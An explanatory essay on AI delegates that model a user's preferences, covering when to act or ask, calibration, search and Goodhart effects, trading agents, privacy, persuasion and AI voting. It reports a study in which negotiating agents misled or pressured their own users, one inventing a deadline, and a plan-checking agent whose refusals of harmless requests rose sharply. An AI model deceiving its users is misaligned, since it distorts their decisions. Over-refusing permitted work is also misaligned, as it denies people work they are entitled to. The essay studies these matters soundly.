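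To find acceptable options, the compass can first remove any option that another matches or beats on every criterion. C is worse than B on career and no better on family, and D is worse than B on both, so A and B remain. With many criteria, this step removes very few options. If Ana had ten unrelated criteria, the chance that one of two jobs would be better on all of them would be only one in 512. The compass can narrow the set further by using a range of weights. If Ana is sure that career matters between 1.1 and 1.3 times as much as family, A scores higher than B throughout that range. If her range is 0.9 to 1.3, both jobs remain.

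For a choice as important as a job, the delegate should then return the decision to Ana and explain the conflict. It could tell her that A is better for her career, that B is better for her family, and that the result depends on whether career matters more than about 1.05 times as much as family. She might find that comparison impossible, but she could still notice that the compass had left something out, such as the colleagues she would work with.

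If Ana picks job A, a program that treats every choice as a preference will record that career matters more to her than family, and will apply that to her future choices. But she may have picked it without thinking it was better. Chang suggests that in such cases a person can commit to an option and so give themselves new reasons to favour it. The compass should therefore record that Ana took job A, and later prompt her to say whether she preferred it, just picked one, or decided to become someone who puts her career first.

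## Letting the model act, negotiate and vote

A delegate that returned every decision to Ana would save her no time, so it needs a rule for when to act alone. A simple rule compares two costs:

act if (chance of error × cost of an error) < cost of interrupting

Suppose the delegate has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option, and an interruption loses Ana 1 point. If an error would lose her 20 points, acting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the delegate should ask. If an error would lose her only 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a rule of this kind minimises expected loss, and expresses it as a threshold. An agent should act if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (loss from asking / loss from an error). For Ana, the threshold is 95% when an error loses her 20 points and 80% when it loses her 5.

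The idea is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz weighed expected benefits and drawbacks in a similar way for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings.

The rule assumes that Ana's answer will be right and that the delegate can only act or ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds the options of staying silent and of offering something the person can reject, such as a draft. It scores all four options with one formula, which adds immediate and long-term benefits and subtracts weighted penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. Ana could check a draft reply to her landlord in ten seconds, so a draft will often be better than sending the reply or asking her what to write.

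### Honest probabilities

The rule works only if the delegate's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the delegate is right 90% of the time but puts that probability at 97%. When an error would lose 20 points, it calculates an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 and acts. The true expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, while asking would have lost only 1. If it puts the probability at 70% instead, it asks even when an error would lose only 5 points, because it calculates an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. It then loses 1 point by asking, to avoid a true expected loss of 0.5. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias, in either direction.

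*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model estimate whether the user's answer to a question would help enough to justify the effort of giving it. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules in tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adapted the method and got a worse result. The model lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs and gives each a probability. It then predicts the replies to up to four questions, and asks the best one if the answer should make the leading interpretation sufficiently more likely. Among the questions that passed this test, the model's estimates of their value had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a judge's ratings, so they didn't help identify the more useful questions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the estimates measured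 only uncertainty. But limiting the number of times the agent could interrupt worked better for the same burden on the user, so a limit may be safer until tests show that a compass's probabilities are accurate.

### Searching for the highest score

Searching through many options creates another problem. When Ana's compass scores flats, some scores will be too high and others too low. The flat with the highest score is probably good, but its score is probably too high. This error grows as the delegate searches more flats. It is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

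Suppose the flats' true value to Ana has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the compass's errors have the same standard deviation. Then, on average, half of the winning score is error. Suppose also that one listing in a thousand is misleading, and the compass scores it 10 although the flat is average.

| Flats searched | Winner's score, no misleading listings | Winner's true value, no misleading listings | Winner's true value, 1 in 1,000 misleading |
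|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A longer search still finds Ana a better flat when no listings are misleading, although the flat falls further short of its score. When some are misleading, searching 1,000 flats gives a worse result than searching 10, and searching 10,000 almost always leads to choosing a misleading listing.

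Sellers have an obvious reason to produce such listings, and *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that shopping agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". A delegate could lower the scores of items unlike any Ana has judged, since its errors on those items are probably larger. It could also show her the top five flats instead of applying for the highest-ranked one.

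### Checks between an agent and its actions

A separate program can also protect the user by checking each plan before the agent carries it out. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025) built one in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* and named it after Freud's term for the conscience. It could check a purchase after one agent finds the product online and before another pays for it. The user picks written sets of rules, called constitutions, such as those for a vegan diet or Jewish dietary law, and sets how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. The superego agent compares every plan with these rules and with a minimum ethical standard for all users. It can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user.

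The benchmark tests used only the minimum standard, so they measured general safety rather than fit with anyone's personal values. On a set of harmful requests, the superego raised the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52.6% to 99.4%. At first, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from about 5% to about 75%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rewriting the standard cut refusals of harmless requests from about 52% to 2.3%, the same rate as without the superego, and the system still refused 96.6% of harmful ones. Watson and colleagues revised the standard after studying mistakes on the same benchmark, so the system may do worse on new requests.

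The evidence for the personal rules is much weaker. Watson and colleagues designed a test in which an agent shops for someone with a severe nut allergy, but they published results only for the general benchmarks and haven't yet run their planned user studies. When they loaded 28 constitutions to plan a picnic, the model used only a few of them and cited others that didn't exist, including a "Trauma-Aware" one. For Ana's allergy, a few lines of code that reject any product listing nuts would probably be safer.

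*Personal Intelligence* (Montes, 2026) proposes a Personal Preference Substrate, a store of preferences that its owner can inspect, correct, delete and move to another service. Each entry records where it came from, what supports it and how long it is likely to stay valid. The store keeps claims about the world, such as how long a washing machine lasts, separate from the owner's preferences.

A "boundary layer" then controls what data leaves the store and what agents may do. Each agent gets only the entries it needs for its task, so a shop's agent might learn Ana's shoe size but not her blood pressure. She could let an agent draft emails but not send them. Actions with serious consequences must be reversible or have her explicit approval.

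For medical, legal and financial decisions, Montes would have the system always ask, however confident it is. In practice this hardly differs from the act-or-ask rule. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption, that rule requires 99.99% confidence to act, and no personal model has come close to that accuracy in tests. Always asking also protects Ana if the model's confidence is too high. The proposal as a whole is untested and has not been peer reviewed.

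In *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, Sosebee (2026) outlines an automated advocate that would speak for its user's values. Designers could give a general model information about those values with each request, or train a model on them. A second system would keep the advocate up to date. Sosebee calls the outline "not a concrete proposal". The outline builds on an essay by Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who imagines advocates that negotiate for their users in a split second. Krier thinks the hardest part is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and producing evidence of that alignment.

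### Trials with agents that trade

AI agents have already traded real goods for specific people. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each employee's agent then had $100 to spend, and that the agents posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but a second identical snowboard was worth much less to him than the first.

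Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of them, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Ana could therefore have a poor delegate for years without realising it. This was the developer's own pilot, with volunteers trading with colleagues, and a company selling to Ana would probably bargain harder.

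Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in this trial, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their agents' instructions and the results varied more than in negotiations between humans. So the user's wording may matter more in some settings than in others.

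Choosing the right product may be harder than getting a good price. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents simulating particular shoppers usually matched those shoppers' decisions about whether to buy but tended to pick different products.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much control people should hand over to an AI. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips with access to an adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, or a delegate that acted alone. Participants preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only with the delegate. The same AI model powered all three and made better offers than the players did, but players often changed or ignored its advice.

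This gives only limited support for letting a delegate act alone. The researchers had told each player how much each chip was worth to that player, so there was no doubt about what anyone wanted. Ana's compass will sometimes be wrong about what she wants, and some of her overrides would correct its mistakes.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that an agent can negotiate better deals for its user when it consults them. They ran 11,200 simulated negotiations across eight models, comparing agents given a full description of the user's preferences at the start with agents that had to consult a simulated user, who also approved the final deal. Consultation raised the user's payout by 13.7% on average, and an opening conversation alone produced about half of that gain. But consultation produced no significant gain in two games where the parties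 divided several kinds of item and each privately valued them differently. A delegate bargaining over Ana's many preferences would often face that kind of negotiation.

The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games. One announced that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Agents misled or pressured even users who sent only neutral replies, and doing so didn't lead to better deals. If agents treat real people the same way, a delegate could ask Ana at the right moment and still distort her answer. She should be able to see the actual offers as well as her delegate's summary.

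### Who holds the model

An accurate model of what Ana wants is also useful to anyone who wants something from her. A shop could estimate the most she would pay, a political campaign could choose the argument most likely to persuade her, and a fraudster could write to her sister in her style. The risk is greater if the company that holds the model also sells goods or advertising.

A shop might be able to set her price without seeing the model. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had AI agents shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary consumers. Some agents had only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. For every extra dollar in the consumer's limit, the estimate rose by a dollar on average,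 and the typical error was $48 on limits from $50 to $500. Deleting every mention of the consumer's job and lifestyle from the conversations did little to hide the limit, because the agents' questions and reactions to prices were enough to reveal it.

The estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar when the agent got a budget figure and was told to keep it secret, rather than getting a description. But that agent also knew less about what the consumer liked.

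Alavi and Nozari chose the limits themselves and wrote descriptions to match, so the model may have recovered a stereotype of what consultants pay. A real consultant might refuse to spend more than $40. Even so, a shop could profit from rough estimates. This is a problem for Montes's boundary layer, which could keep Ana's profile from the shop but couldn't hide how her agent behaves. Alavi and Nozari suggest an intermediary that would make shoppers anonymous, though they would lose some personalisation.

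The evidence on personalised persuasion is mixed. In a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues that reached 3.5 million people, adverts that matched a person's level of extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than others. Critics replied that Facebook's system influenced who saw each advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those facts, its advantage could have been due to chance.

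A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, also from 2025, tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation shifted attitudes by less than one extra percentage point, while training a model to be persuasive had a much bigger effect. All these studies used far less information than a good compass would hold. Personal data probably has to predict someone's reactions before it can help to persuade them, so a compass that served Ana better would also be more dangerous if someone used it to manipulate her.

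Several proposals would give users more control. Montes would keep the main copy on the owner's device, along with a log of what it has disclosed, to whom and for what purpose, because small disclosures can together identify someone. Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over their profiles. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies holding sensitive data should have a duty of loyalty to their users, as doctors and lawyers have to their clients. Such a duty would help Ana even if she owned the file, because she could still depend on a company's software to use it.

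European law already gives people the right to take data they have given one service and move them to another. However, regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from those data from this right, and most of a compass is inferred.

### Models that vote

A delegate could also vote for Ana, perhaps on the hundreds of small council decisions she has no time to study. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues designed such a system for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. They used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to a website called Moral Machine, or about 14 answers each. Their method has four steps:

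1. Collect each person's choices between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident.
2. Fit a model to each person's choices, with weights for features such as the victims' ages.
3. Average everyone's weights to get one summary model.
4. Use the summary model to choose the outcome in each new dilemma.

Averaging people's weights makes the system fast, because it doesn't have to consult a million models during an accident. But people who answer more consistently tend to get larger weights, as with Bradley-Terry scores, so they count for more in the average even though they may not care more than others.

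WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, keeps people's models separate. The team worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh whose staff had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients built models of how they would decide. For each donation, every model ranks the organisations that could receive it and gives them points by rank, and staff see the organisations with the most points. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. Lee and colleagues reported that food was distributed more fairly, and found that building the models exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions.

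In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) suggest building the individual models through conversation. In one of their studies, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed their reasons, suggested others they might consider, and asked about the cases it was least sure of. People's ideas of respect varied widely, and the personal models captured them significantly better than the baseline systems did.

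Language models can also predict votes on proposals that nobody has broken down into features, an approach sometimes called augmented democracy. In 2024, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo trained models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models correctly predicted 69% to 76% of people's other choices, which was better than assuming that people support everything their side proposes. When a sample covered less than about a third of the participants, adding predicted answers gave a more accurate estimate of how the whole group ranked the policies than the sample alone.

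Srijoni Majumdar, Edith Elkind and Evangelos Pournaras have since simulated AI voters in real elections. The AI voters were less consistent on complex ballots, such as rankings of many projects, than in simple majority votes. These errors had less effect under voting rules designed to give different groups a fair share of the result. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes AI representatives that would negotiate for their constituents using a detailed model of their values, but this is still only a proposal.

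### Adding up different people's utilities

A vote ignores how much people care, so it might seem better to add up their utilities. Suppose Ana's building can afford either a bike shed or a garden:

| | Bike shed | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 |
| Her neighbour | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

The shed wins, but the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. The neighbour's utilities would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 3, but the totals would then be 17 for the shed and 18 for the garden. Neither person's choices can show which unit is right, because each person chooses only between their own prospects.

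Somebody therefore has to choose a common scale. One way is to give everyone 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best, but with only two outcomes this is the same as an ordinary vote, and Ana and her neighbour would tie. Measuring preferences in euros gives more weight to the rich, because €100 matters less to them. People could instead judge how much each outcome would affect each person, as friends do when they decide who gets the comfortable bed. That seems closest to what we want to measure, but it requires a moral judgement about what counts. Any scale based on strength of preference also rewards exaggeration, so a delegate that served only Ana would have a reason to exaggerate.

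A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 is the best-known argument for adding utilities. It has three conditions:

- Each person values a risky option at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group values risky options in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

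group utility = a1 × u1 + a2 × u2 + … + an × un

To see why, suppose plan X gives Ana 1 and her neighbour 0, while plan Y gives her 0 and him 1. Tossing a coin between the plans gives each of them an expected 0.5. If plan Z gives both of them 0.5 for certain, they are both indifferent between Z and the toss, so the group must be indifferent too. By the second condition, the toss is worth the average of X and Y to the group, so Z must also be worth that average. The group can't value Z more highly for treating them equally.

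Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the method uses more than people's rankings. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Tripling the utilities in the neighbour's compass and dividing his weight by three gives the same result, and the three conditions don't determine which pair of numbers to use. Somebody has to choose a common scale before "everyone counts equally" has a definite meaning.

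The conditions are also open to dispute. Many people's choices break the first one, and it can't hold for someone with incomplete preferences. The result also depends on people agreeing about probabilities, but people voting on a bus lane may disagree about how likely it is to reduce traffic. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores fair procedure. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally badly. The total is the same whether a doctor gives it to the first patient or tosses a coin for it, but most people think the coin toss is fairer.

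Even with an agreed scale or a simple vote, the result can be wrong if the compasses are less accurate for some groups than for others. Gudiño and colleagues found that their models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated participants better. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on a bus lane, and the compasses are right about 95% of people in one group but only 65% in the other. The errors are equally likely in both directions:

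| Group | People | Real yes votes | Accuracy | Predicted yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well predicted | 700 | 315 | 95% | about 319 |
| Poorly predicted | 300 | 240 | 65% | 177 |
| Town | 1,000 | 555 | 86% | about 496 |

The town wants the bus lane by 555 to 445, but it narrowly loses in the vote the compasses predict. If the compasses had been right about 86% of people in both groups, they would have predicted about 540 yes votes and the lane would have passed. Random errors push a group's predicted vote towards an even split, so the group with the less accurate compasses loses some influence even though the errors don't favour either side. Adding citizens doesn't help. To correct the total, the town would have to ask a random sample of people in each group how they would vote.
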